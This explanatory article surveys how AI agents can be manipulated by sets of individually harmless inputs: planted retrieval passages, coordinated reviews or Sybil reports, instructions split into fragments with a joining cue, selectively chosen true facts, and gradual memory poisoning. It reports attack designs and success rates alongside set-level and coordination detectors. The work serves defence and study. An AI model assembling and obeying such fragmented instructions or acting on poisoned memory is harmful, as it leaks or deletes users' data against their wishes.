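# Detecting manipulation of AI agents built from individually harmless inputs

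## When harmless items add up to manipulation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search, read files, send messages, make purchases or run code on someone's behalf. It works in a loop, which *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of data leaks from agents, divides into observing, reasoning and acting. A layer of software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives at each turn and carries out the actions the model proposes. Most of the agent's information about its current task comes from that text, much of which other people wrote and other software selected.

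Anyone who controls part of the text an AI agent reads can try to steer its decisions. The best-known way is to hide an instruction in one document. A less obvious way is to use several documents, memories or messages that each look harmless on their own. For example, ten favourable reviews of a supplier may come from ten honest customers or from a single seller. Software that checks the reviews one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the problem is in how they relate to each other.

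### How items reach an agent

Here, an item is one document, memory entry, message or tool result. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security evaluation of the models inside agents, lists the outside sources that can carry an attack: uploaded documents, files indexed for search, entries in memory databases, tool outputs and tool descriptions. Three channels matter most for manipulation that combines harmless items.

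The first case is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. An embedding model turns the question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers. The system scores each passage by how closely its numbers match the question's, then pastes the k best into the prompt for the answering model, often called the reader. The collection may hold millions of passages while k is five or ten, so an attacker can change the answer by planting a few documents that the system will fetch. This is called retrieval poisoning. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested three passages per targeted question, worded differently but supporting the same false answer. At least one reached the top five in 94.1% of cases. All three did in 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the reader's evidence from a negligible share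 of the collection. The experiment put the passages directly into a shortlist of about 50 candidates, so these figures cover only the last stage of retrieval and don't measure whether the passages would have made the shortlist.

Memory works similarly, but with a delay. The harness stores notes from earlier sessions, such as a user's preference or the outcome of a task, and later fetches those that seem relevant to a new task. A claim that enters one conversation can therefore turn up as background knowledge in another. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on personal agents, calls the defining property persistence, meaning that the harm can appear in a later, innocent task, after the attacker has stopped sending anything. A note may also remain in memory after the record of its source is lost.

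The remaining channel is messages, from people or from other agents. One person can write from several accounts, and security researchers call each false identity a Sybil. But a system of agents can produce the same effect without an attacker. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that sends one source to several other agents and gets back several reports, which then look like corroboration. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" when it adds no information about the question beyond the existing reports, regardless of who wrote it or how it is worded.

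### The problem stated formally

Let an agent face a question q and receive a set of items S = {x₁, …, xₙ}. A per-item filter f gives each item a suspicion score without looking at the others, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold τ. Let S₀ be a fair sample of the evidence on q, meaning roughly what the agent would have received if nobody with a stake in the answer had written, copied or selected items to influence it. Write D(q, S) for the decision that the agent reaches from S. Manipulation by harmless-looking items is then the case where

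f(xᵢ) < τ for every i, and yet D(q, S) ≠ D(q, S₀).

Anyone can check the condition on the left by running the filter. The condition on the right is harder to check because the defender doesn't have S₀. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) avoids needing S₀ by comparing two slanted sets with each other. The agent chooses a remote-work policy on a scale from 0 (office) to 2 (remote), once after reading items that favour the office and once after reading a mirrored set that favours remote work. The average difference between the two choices, Δ, measures how far the selection controls the decision; zero means no average effect. In one test, each set held 50 short synthetic posts, 40 leaning one way and 10 neutral, and none contained instructions. For Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, Δ was −0.68: the office-leaning selection moved 34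 of 50 decisions from remote-first to hybrid. Reordering one balanced set of posts had no significant effect. Gemma 4-e4b, another small model, chose hybrid every time.

Usman adds that an agent should update on relevant evidence, and that Δ does not measure which answer is right. A changed decision is therefore not proof of manipulation. Manipulation depends on whether the agent or its developer mistook a slanted selection for a representative one. The formal statement expresses this condition with the term "fair sample", but people can disagree about what a fair sample of opinion on remote work would look like.

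The formal statement also separates this problem from ordinary prompt injection, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as untrusted input hijacking the agent's behaviour. Typically one web page or email contains the attack, such as a line that tells the agent to forward the user's files. A filter that checks each item separately may miss that line, but it could catch it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), includes countermeasures such as detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and marking which text is data. These all look for, or guard against, an instruction inside the data. Ten product reviews contain no instruction, so a model that perfectly separates data from instructions will still use the reviews to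 make its decision, as it is supposed to.

### Ten reviews of one supplier

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI shopping agents and found that they respond to price, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, though by amounts that vary widely between models. Suppose a purchasing agent must choose between suppliers A and B, and starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that A is better. It then reads ten reviews, each favouring A with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which means that such a review is 1.5 times as likely to appear if A is better as it is if B is better.

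Bayes' rule in its odds form is a multiplication: the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence. If ten customers wrote the ten reviews independently, the odds become ¼ × 1.5¹⁰, about 14.4 to 1, and the probability that A is better rises to about 94%. If all ten repeat one source, the agent has a single piece of evidence. The odds become ¼ × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. Between these extremes the answer depends on how many sources stand behind the ten texts, assuming that copies add nothing:

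| Independent sources behind the ten reviews | Odds that A is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 7 | 4.27 | 81% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 94% |

An agent that buys from the supplier more likely to be better should switch to A if the reviews come from four independent sources. It should stay with B if they all come from one source, but it will confidently switch if it assumes there are ten. The multiplication is correct in every row, but the mistaken assumption of independence can't be detected from any single review. For example, a filter that examines the seventh review finds a mildly positive text that, alone, would raise the probability from 20% to 27%.

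Reading the reviews together cannot reliably show whether they are independent. Bara proves this for the smallest case, in which two reports agree, each source is right 70% of the time, and the two possible answers start out equally likely. If the second report is a copy, the probability that they are right is 0.70. If it is independent, the probability is about 0.845. The wording is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the wording must give a probability that is off by at least 0.072 in one of them. Bara grants that similar wording can suggest a common origin, but it cannot guarantee one. Wrongly assuming independence matters more as the number of reports grows. Bara had a small language model repeatedly extract a revenue figure from short invented company memos, then pooled the results as if they were independent. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true figure 94.0%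 of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same memo.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) notes that mistaking a relayed report for a new observation counts evidence twice, and that the opposite mistake throws evidence away. Reports from one source can also be partly independent, as when two journalists attend the same press conference and make different errors. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source. They are worth 3 independent reports when their errors are independent, 1.70 when the correlation between their correctness is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and 1 when they are pure copies. So "count each source once" is not a safe default instruction. Two strong models, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol, followed it in all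 744 test cases where the errors were independent, and their answers were further from the correct probability than without the instruction.

Some language models make the supplier mistake in practice. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one news report, and 71% when given three identical reprints under three outlet names. The model phi4 went from 21% to 90%. When the three copies carried one outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none, so for that model the increase came from the apparent variety of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better and stopped accepting the claims when given a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story. Models can also give additional evidence less than its full weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and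 Kellis, 2026) found across twelve models that successive pieces of evidence moved the answer by less than the sum of their separate effects. The supplier calculation is therefore a benchmark for what an agent ought to conclude, and real agents depart from it in both directions.

Honest sources often repeat one another, so an attacker who copies one claim into ten places is imitating something ordinary. Metales and colleagues sampled 200,000 news articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of these copies came from wire services, syndication or sharing within one media group. In medicine, several papers may report on one clinical trial, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) is about models that give such papers too much weight as separate evidence.

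### Point anomalies and group anomalies

The filter misses what statisticians call a group anomaly, or collective anomaly, which is a set of observations that is abnormal as a whole although each member looks normal alone. A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out by itself. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019), a survey, illustrates both with a credit-card statement. A $1,127.80 charge at a café is a point anomaly. A run of $75 charges at a shop called Mobil Mart is a group anomaly, though any one of them would look normal. According to another survey, *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020), some methods that find point anomalies miss collective ones entirely. Lowering the filter's threshold is a poor remedy because it would also flag every honest $75 purchase. The alternative is a set-level detector, which judges items together and can flag a group even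 when each member would pass alone.

This problem arose in three other fields long before it affected AI agents. Social media companies call it coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which accounts or sites act together while posing as independent. In fraud control, it is called a salami attack, which means stealing in many steps, each too small to notice. In database security, it is called an aggregation attack, in which someone combines pieces of information they are allowed to see to work out a protected fact.

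### Attack success, false alarms and AUC

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the agent gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) assembled truthful fragments from social media into feeds that suggested a rumour. Of the 14 models tested, 12 accepted the rumour in more than 65% of cases. An agent can also have a low ASR and still perform badly. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that near-identical planted passages produced the attacker's answer in only 4.0% of cases, but 83.6% of outputs missed the correct answer, through refusals and other errors that ASR leaves out.

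Hu and colleagues built a monitor that flagged 144 of 158 manipulated feeds (91.1%). It also flagged 7 of 158 ordinary chronological feeds about the same events, a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. If one feed in a thousand were manipulated, a monitor with these rates would raise nearly 50 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Most detectors give each case a score and flag it if the score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest cases. AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An AUC can only be interpreted if one knows what the honest cases were.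 Hu and colleagues scored feeds by how strongly their posts promoted a claim. The score distinguished attack feeds from ordinary chronological feeds with an AUC of 0.980, but the AUC fell to 0.502 when the honest feeds had been assembled by the same procedure around claims that were not rumours.

### What "benign" can mean

Papers on these attacks often call the individual items benign, and the word covers at least three different things.

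"Harmless" can mean that each item is true. In one case from Hu and colleagues, posts about the Charlie Hebdo attack placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. Both statements were accurate and would have passed a fact-check, but the model concluded that he was the first victim, which neither post established.

Elsewhere, "harmless" means free of instructions. The passages that Li and colleagues planted contain no instructions, but they argue for a false answer, so a fact-checker with the right reference could catch each one. Usman's posts contain no instructions either, but most are opinions about office life, which a fact-checker couldn't mark true or false.

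"Harmless" can also mean only that a particular filter did not flag the item. That depends on the filter and its threshold as much as on the item, so a better filter can change the result. The formal statement uses only this sense of the word, in the condition f(xᵢ) < τ, which does not require an item to be true or free of instructions. A defence that works against false passages without instructions may therefore do nothing against true ones, even if the papers on both attacks describe them as sets of benign documents.

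## Four ways the parts can combine

A set of harmless-looking items can steer an agent in at least four ways. An attacker can split an instruction into pieces, arrange for several texts to support the same claim, choose true facts that suggest an unproven conclusion, or change the agent's memory a little at a time. Each method relies on the agent to carry out part of the manipulation, and each leaves signs in a different place.

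| Form | What the attacker spreads across the items | What the agent adds | Where a detector can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split instruction | Parts of a command | The joined command, and the action | The request to join the parts; an action the user never asked for |
| Coordinated agreement | Support for one claim | The assumption that the supporters are independent | Shared origin, timing or ownership |
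| Selected truths | Accurate facts | A link between the facts that no item states | The gap between what the items establish and what the agent concludes |
| Slow accumulation | Small changes to memory | Trust in its own notes | The history of the entries and their direction over time |

### A split instruction

In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the multi-agent version of this attack a "compositional fragment trap". An attacker divides a malicious text among web pages, emails, PDFs or calendar notes, and several agents on a team each read a piece and report what they found. The full text comes together only when the team combines its reports, so no agent's own filter checks more than a fragment. Franklin and colleagues compare this to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

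They also call the trap "currently more hypothetical". Their evidence comes from backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker has built into a model, and in particular from those that work only when several separate keys all appear. Franklin was less cautious on X, writing that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. For fragment traps, the paper's evidence supports its own wording better than Franklin's.

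Later in the year, *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents directly. It gave seven models ordinary tasks involving email, the code-hosting site GitHub and the workplace chat program Slack. The attacker controlled some of the content the agent fetched, but not the user's request or the system's instructions. Each model faced 81 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal, which was to leak data, damage someone's reputation or delete something. The attacker split the malicious command into two incomplete fragments and placed them, with a cue to combine them, in about 8,000 tokens (word pieces) of neutral filler. An automatic search adapted the wording to each model.

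This attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average. A comparison attack that used the same kind of search, but kept the command whole and added no filler, succeeded in 32.8%. Success rates varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B carried out the attacker's goal in 91.4% of cases and GPT-5.6-Luna in 8.6%. On GPT-4.1, the split command did about as well as the whole one (58.0% against 56.8%). On Ministral-3-14B, a different whole-command attack did better than the split one.

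On the four models where the split attack had gained most, the command's fragments succeeded in 75.3% of cases with filler and never without it. The whole command succeeded in 29.3% of cases without filler and 25.3% with it. A defender might try to exploit the fragments' reliance on filler by condensing retrieved text before the agent acts on it, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

The split instruction is the weakest of the four as an example of a set with no suspicious member, because it's debatable whether the cue is harmless. The cue names no target, action, tool or data, and it never succeeded alone when Lee and colleagues took attacks that had worked and replaced both fragments with filler. But it is still an instruction, placed in content that the agent was only supposed to read. That means it isn't harmless in the second sense given in the previous section, and a filter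 that looks for instructions inside data could detect it. Such a filter would have to distinguish the cue from legitimate phrases that also direct a reader to combine things, such as "read this together with the appendix". Lee and colleagues leave tests against stronger defences to future work, so their success rates don't show how many cues a good filter would miss.

The fragments can arrive separately. When Lee and colleagues put them in separate tool results, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attempt in this version. Lee and colleagues also changed other parts of the attack, so the drop from 61.4% doesn't measure the effect of separation alone. A single agent read both results, so the experiment doesn't directly test the multi-agent trap that Franklin and colleagues describe.

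These parts add up to a command, so a set-level detector that examines the fragments and the cue together can look for a complete instruction. It can also ignore the text and compare the agent's next action with the user's request, because forwarding a confidential report to a stranger is out of place however the agent was led to do it. The attacks also often disrupted the user's own task, which agents finished in only 49.4% of attacked cases, so some users would have had a visible failure to investigate.

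### Coordinated agreement

An attacker can also spread support for a claim, rather than the parts of a command, across several inputs, as with the ten supplier reviews or the three passages that Li and colleagues planted for each question. Franklin and colleagues describe a case that didn't involve language models, in which attackers fed navigation apps traffic data from nonexistent drivers and sent real cars into one bottleneck. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Cui and Du, in which simulated agents passed as independent voices and could push a group of agents towards a wrong consensus.

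The attacker has reason to vary the wording, because identical reviews are easy to find by comparing texts, and near-copies rarely produced the attacker's answer in Lee and Kim's benchmark of Sybil passages. But the passages can't differ in every respect, because a retrieval system fetches only texts close to the question. Suppose it measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, where 1 means the same direction, and every planted passage has a similarity of at least s to the question. The angle between two passages is then at most twice the largest angle between a passage and the question, so their similarity to each other is at least 2s² − 1, or 0.62 when s = 0.9.

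Honest passages fetched for the same question satisfy the same bound as planted ones, so a detector that flags texts for resembling one another will also flag a lot of good retrieval. It has to look for more similarity than the shared question explains, or look outside the text at who registered the sites, when the accounts posted and which source each report used.

Unanimity can also suggest that sources are not independent, especially when the question is hard. Ten independent sources that are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question would all agree in about 2.8% of cases (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰). If each is right 95% of the time, they would all agree in about 60% of cases. But a lack of independence does not prove manipulation, since honest newspapers that reprint the same wire story would also agree.

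### Selected truths

An attacker who uses only true statements leaves nothing for a fact-checker to correct. Hu and colleagues tested this with a system they named Generative Montage, after the film technique of placing shots next to each other so that viewers infer a connection. They used 4,950 pieces of evidence and 1,090 rumours, some false and others unverified, from Twitter posts about six events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view.

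For each rumour, GPT-4.1-mini played three roles. A Writer selected facts and drafted a narrative, an Editor turned it into a sequence of short posts, and a Director checked the posts against the source records and sent drafts back for revision. None of them could present the rumour as an established fact. The posts then appeared in a simulated feed under several publisher names.

The agent under attack worked as a news analyst. It first read the feed without knowing the rumour, and reported its conclusions and its confidence. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it. Each model did this five times per rumour. Hu and colleagues write E for the selected evidence, h* for the rumour and F for the finished feed. An attack succeeds if every post agrees with the source record, E ⊭ h* (the evidence does not establish the rumour), and the agent still accepts h* after reading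 F. This definition avoids the hard question of what a fair sample S₀ would have looked like. A careful reader can check from the evidence itself whether it establishes the rumour.

#### The Charlie Hebdo example

The rumour in this case was that Ahmed Merabet, the police officer, was the first victim. The feed had seven posts, with a mention of the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed between his appearance at the scene and the report of his death. In its first report, which stated a confidence of 0.92, the agent wrote that the timeline suggested an early encounter. The agent then accepted the rumour in all five runs.

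The posts support much less than that. Twelve people died in the attack, so a reader who knew nothing else might give Merabet a 1 in 12 chance of having died first. The report of his death doesn't raise that chance, because the other eleven died too. His presence near the beginning may raise it, by an amount that depends on where the other victims were. The agent inferred when Merabet died relative to the others from his place in the story.

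The agent made a similar inference in the Sydney case, where a count of 13 people appeared beside reports about hostages and it took 13 to be the number of hostages. The Ottawa rumour, that the suspect had converted to Islam, required a much smaller inference because the feed mentioned religious materials, changes in behaviour and reports of a conversion. The acceptance rates below therefore include both serious mistakes and fairly natural readings of incomplete news.

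#### Acceptance across models

Claude-4.5-Haiku (42.4%) and Qwen2.5-3B (55.4%) were the only two of the 14 models that accepted fewer than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance fell across versions of Claude Haiku, from 91.5% for version 3 to 76.7% for version 3.5 and 42.4% for version 4.5. Size had no consistent effect. The largest GPT-4.1 model accepted 65.9% and the smallest 85.5%, but among the Qwen2.5 models acceptance rose with size, from 55.4% to 71.9%. None of the models is from 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about the newest agents.

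Agents made many of the mistakes with high confidence. Hu and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent gave its first report a confidence of at least 0.8 and then accepted the rumour. These made up at least half of all runs in 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event.

How the facts were combined made a large difference. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure reached 77.0% acceptance, while a single model working from one prompt with the same pool of evidence reached 26.8%. Acceptance was 63.5% without the Director's revisions and 69.7% without the Editor's sequencing, so sequencing accounted for only about 7 points. The simpler versions also used different prompts and fewer model calls, and some of the gap may come from the full procedure's extra calls. Still, access to true facts that could mislead was clearly not enough for a strong attack, because the attacker also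 had to combine them well.

#### Why a vote and a judge did not help

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of catching the error afterwards. In the first, the system accepted a rumour only if at least three of the five analysts did. It still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the group of models.

This is unsurprising. A majority vote improves on a single voter when the voters err independently and each is right more often than wrong. If five independent analysts each accepted a rumour with probability 0.7, a majority would accept it with probability 0.84, so the vote would be less reliable than a single analyst. These analysts were also not independent, since they all read the same feed.

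The other remedy was a judge, a separate model that read the original feed and all five reports. It accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. It helped in some cases, such as the Ottawa example, where it rejected a rumour that four of the five analysts had accepted. But the judge had no more evidence than the analysts, and it also read their confident explanations. Hu and colleagues tried asking the analysts to reason step by step in two models, but this raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other.

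#### What distinguishes these feeds

Even the strongest posts from misleading feeds were persuasive mainly alongside the other posts in their original feed. Hu and colleagues took a separate collection of feeds and picked from each the post that most increased a model's belief in the rumour when the model read it alone. They then inserted these posts into ordinary feeds about the same events. Across six models, this had no consistent effect on belief.

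The pattern of influence across a whole feed did not identify attacks either. Hu and colleagues measured how much the posts in a feed differed in their separate effects on a model. In synthetic tests with known facts, this measure barely separated attacks from narratives written around randomly chosen facts (AUC 0.42 to 0.55). With a threshold set on short, plain statements, it also flagged 81% to 100% of narratives whose conclusions the evidence fully established. Good evidence also changes a model's conclusions, so a detector based on strong influence will keep flagging honest arguments.

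The better clue is the missing step between the posts and the conclusion, which Hu and colleagues' defence, Grounded Monitor, looks for. This works best when there is a definite claim to check. Usman's slanted sets of posts about remote work also steer the agent through the selection of posts, but they lead to a choice of policy, and opinions can't establish which policy is right the way a casualty list would establish who died first.

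### Slow accumulation

Memory lets an attacker spread a set of inputs over time. Suppose the purchasing agent again starts with odds of 1 to 4 that supplier A is better. In each session it stores one note that favours A with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The first note moves the probability from 20% to about 22%. After fifteen notes it is 51%, and the agent switches supplier. If a filter checks each note when the agent writes it, the change it measures is never more than about two and a half points.

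The notes can also take effect together instead of adding up one by one. Franklin and colleagues describe "latent memory poisoning", in which stored data seem innocent until a particular later task brings them back together. *MemIncept*, presented in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is an attack of this kind. A single memory strong enough to change the agent's behaviour often looks malicious, while one that looks ordinary often has little effect. To get around this trade-off, *MemIncept* uses several ordinary-looking requests whose records support one another when the agent retrieves them for a related task.

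In tests on several kinds of agent, these cooperating sets did much better than single records and succeeded about as often as openly malicious entries. They were also hard for both automated filters and human readers to flag. The paper concludes that defenders need to check how memories interact over time, as well as whether each one looks safe.

Existing memories may make such attacks harder. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested three models with clinical data and found that attacks were far less effective when the agent already had legitimate memories. An attacker's entries then have to compete with legitimate ones to influence the agent. An experiment that starts with an almost empty memory could therefore overstate the danger to an agent with a long history. It is unclear how well existing memories would protect against a set of records like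 *MemIncept*'s, which are meant to be retrieved together.

#### Delay without accumulation

Many memory attacks last a long time but need only one entry. In *Hidden in Memory*, an attacker uses a document, web page or code repository to make an assistant store an invented fact about its user. The fact can lie dormant and affect several later conversations. GPT-5.5 stored such entries in up to 99.8% of cases. The attack in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes a single plausible change to memory, chosen for the damage it will do to later tasks. These attacks are serious, but in principle a good enough check on the one entry could stop them without a set-level detector.

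At the other extreme, an attacker may influence an agent's memory without writing any false entry. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of how agents form memories, varies which experiences an agent receives, their order, and which ones it retains. An agent that keeps records of its successes with one supplier but loses those with another will come to prefer the first, even though every record is accurate. This is also selection, but it happens over months, and the agent's own memory software does part of it.

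#### Copies that outlive the original

An agent also writes new memories under the influence of old ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measures this by looking at every later session in which the agent retrieves poisoned content. It sets o = 1 if the agent retrieves one of the entries from the original attack, and d = 1 if it retrieves a different entry that carries the same content. Each such session then falls into one of three groups:

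- **Persistence only** (o = 1, d = 0): the original entry is still at work.
- **Propagation only** (o = 0, d = 1): the agent is reading a later entry that carries the content on.
- **Both** (o = 1, d = 1).

The three shares add up to 1. They matter for cleanup because deleting the original entries removes all the poisoned content only from sessions in the first group. In the other groups, a record the agent produced still contains the attacker's claim.

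To detect slow accumulation, a defender needs a log of when each entry arrived, where it came from and which decision it supported. Fifteen favourable notes could reflect fifteen good deliveries, but the log might show that one outside contact supplied them all.

### Removing one item at a time

The four forms also give different results in a test that removes one item and reruns the agent to see whether its decision changes. Some intervention of this kind is often necessary. Zou and colleagues prove that if changes to two different memories lead to the same observable behaviour, nobody can tell which memory was responsible just by watching the agent.

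Split instructions usually fail this test because most of the parts are necessary. Lee and colleagues removed one fragment at a time from attacks that had worked on four models. Between 0% and 29.3% of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the model and environment. Those successes show that some fragments revealed more of the command than the label "incomplete" suggests.

When a manipulation relies on coordinated agreement, removing one input changes little. If the purchasing agent treats ten reviews as independent, removing one lowers the odds for supplier A from 14.4 to 9.6, and the probability from 94% to 91%. The agent still buys from A whichever review the defender removes, so a test that looks for a single responsible review will flag none of the ten.

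Selected truths fall in between. When Hu and colleagues removed the post with the strongest individual effect, the verdict changed from true to false in 15.5% of feeds, averaged over six models. Removing another post at random changed it in 4.8%. The models had initially given a verdict of true for about 60% of the feeds, so removing the most influential post corrected roughly one in four of those verdicts, and the remaining posts were enough to sustain the others.

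How well an attack through memory can be detected depends on how far it has gone. *MemAudit* (2026), a method for tracing harmful behaviour back to stored entries, becomes less effective once poisoned memories are dense enough to reinforce one another. It also works only after someone has noticed the harm and can reconstruct what happened.

These differences are a reason to use several specialised detectors. Removal tests suit split instructions but miss large groups of planted reviews. A search for shared origins may catch those reviews, but it will find little when the attacker only selected from true posts by honest strangers. Checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion could catch that selection, but might miss ten planted reviews that all state the attacker's claim. A running total needs a sequence of sessions, so it doesn't help when all the passages arrive in a single retrieval.

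Attacks can also mix the forms, which sometimes helps the defender. The Generative Montage posts were accurate, so a fact-checker could not have caught them, but they came from one producer under several names, which a detector of coordinated accounts might have caught.

Using several detectors does produce more false alarms. Grounded Monitor flagged 4.4% of honest cases on ordinary chronological feeds. If four detectors each had that rate and their errors were independent, about 16.5% of honest cases would trigger at least one of them. A developer can reduce this by using only detectors that match the channels an agent uses. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between tasks doesn't need a detector that watches memory.

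## Look for coordination: from social platforms to retrieved documents

Harmless-looking items can steer an agent only if they work together. A seller who writes all ten reviews of a supplier can vary the wording, but every review has to praise that supplier and appear before the agent decides. These requirements make the seller's reviews more alike than ten customers' reviews would be. A detector can therefore look for the similarities that a campaign depends on, without checking whether any single item is true.

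Attackers' costs also produce patterns in how their accounts behave. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe a trade in which customers order a number of likes or followers by a deadline, and attackers run many accounts from a limited supply of rented or hijacked machines. So the accounts do the same things at about the same time from the same internet addresses. Over one week, 450 Facebook accounts advertising diet pills uploaded their photos from a few addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded theirs from many more addresses and at scattered times.

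A group can also be easier to judge than its members. Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012), in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, found three Amazon reviewers who had each given five stars to the same three products within four days, and had reviewed nothing else. The nine reviews weren't copies of one another, and five of them had received only "helpful" votes from readers. When eight employees of online shops labelled groups like this one, their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier researchers had found individual fake reviews very hard to label.

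### How platforms find coordinated accounts

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure that covers several earlier detectors as special cases. They assume that authentic users act somewhat independently, and treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a recorded behaviour that the accounts in a campaign would probably share, such as links, hashtags, images or posting times. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
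2. Connect each account to the traces it left, for example to every web page it linked to.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Discard the similarities that could easily have arisen by chance.
5. Extract the clusters of accounts that remain connected.

Steps 3 and 4 contain the mathematics. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, give rare items more weight than popular ones, because two accounts that link to an obscure blog have more in common than two that link to the day's main news story. If N accounts are under study and nⱼ of them used item j, the item's weight is

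wⱼ = ln(1 + N/nⱼ).

Each account a becomes a list of numbers xₐ, one per item, equal to the item's weight times the number of times the account used it. The similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

s(a, b) = (xₐ · x_b) / (‖xₐ‖ ‖x_b‖).

Suppose four accounts have each shared three links:

| Account | Links shared |
|---|---|
| W | News story, blog post 1, blog post 2 |
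| X | News story, blog post 1, blog post 2 |
| Y | News story, recipe, match report |
| Z | News story, film review, train timetable |

All four accounts shared the news story, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.69. The two blog posts each have a weight of ln 3 (1.10), and the links that only one account shared each have a weight of ln 5 (1.61). W and X have a similarity of 1. W and Y have only the news story in common, so their similarity is 0.12, compared with 0.33 if every link had the same weight.

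Two accounts with three links each could have a similarity of 1 by chance. To find out how often, we can reassign the twelve shares at random, keeping three shares per account and the original total for each link. Two particular accounts end up with identical sets in 72 of 18,480 equally likely assignments, or 0.4%, and have at least one link in common in about 67%. Chance would therefore rarely produce the match between W and X, but would often produce an overlap like the news story that Y and Z share. A detector that keeps only similarities with a probability below 1% would connect W to X, leave Y and Z unconnected, and report one cluster of two accounts.

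Large platforms need a much stricter cut-off. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a threshold of 0.4% would connect about 200,000 pairs of unrelated accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared 49,333 accounts on five traces and kept only the top 0.001% of similarity scores. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), merging several traces and keeping every similarity above zero connected at least 60% of all possible pairs.

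Using one similarity threshold for every pair of accounts doesn't work well, because busy accounts overlap more by chance. Silva and colleagues estimate that two accounts that have each used hashtags ten times typically have a chance similarity of about 0.2, which rises above 0.9 at 500 uses. In data from a Cuban operation, they found two pairs of accounts with almost the same similarity, about 0.74. The probability of a similarity that high by chance was below 1% for the less active pair and above 90% for the busier pair.

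### Results on Facebook, Twitter and Amazon

Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five traces from Twitter. Their test on hashtags from the 2018 US midterm elections is the most relevant to language models. They reasoned that a campaign could use a language model such as GPT-2 to paraphrase its messages, but that the paraphrases would probably keep the same hashtags. They therefore connected accounts that had posted identical sequences of at least five hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809 accounts in 617 daily groups.

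Coordination in these groups reveals little about intent. The largest group on one day contained 404 accounts that had posted through an app campaigning for gun control. One pair was promoting an online casino, and another was sharing an animal-welfare organisation's list of endorsed candidates. In a separate test on images of the Hong Kong protests, three clusters contained 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect each cluster, because the method doesn't identify malice or automation.

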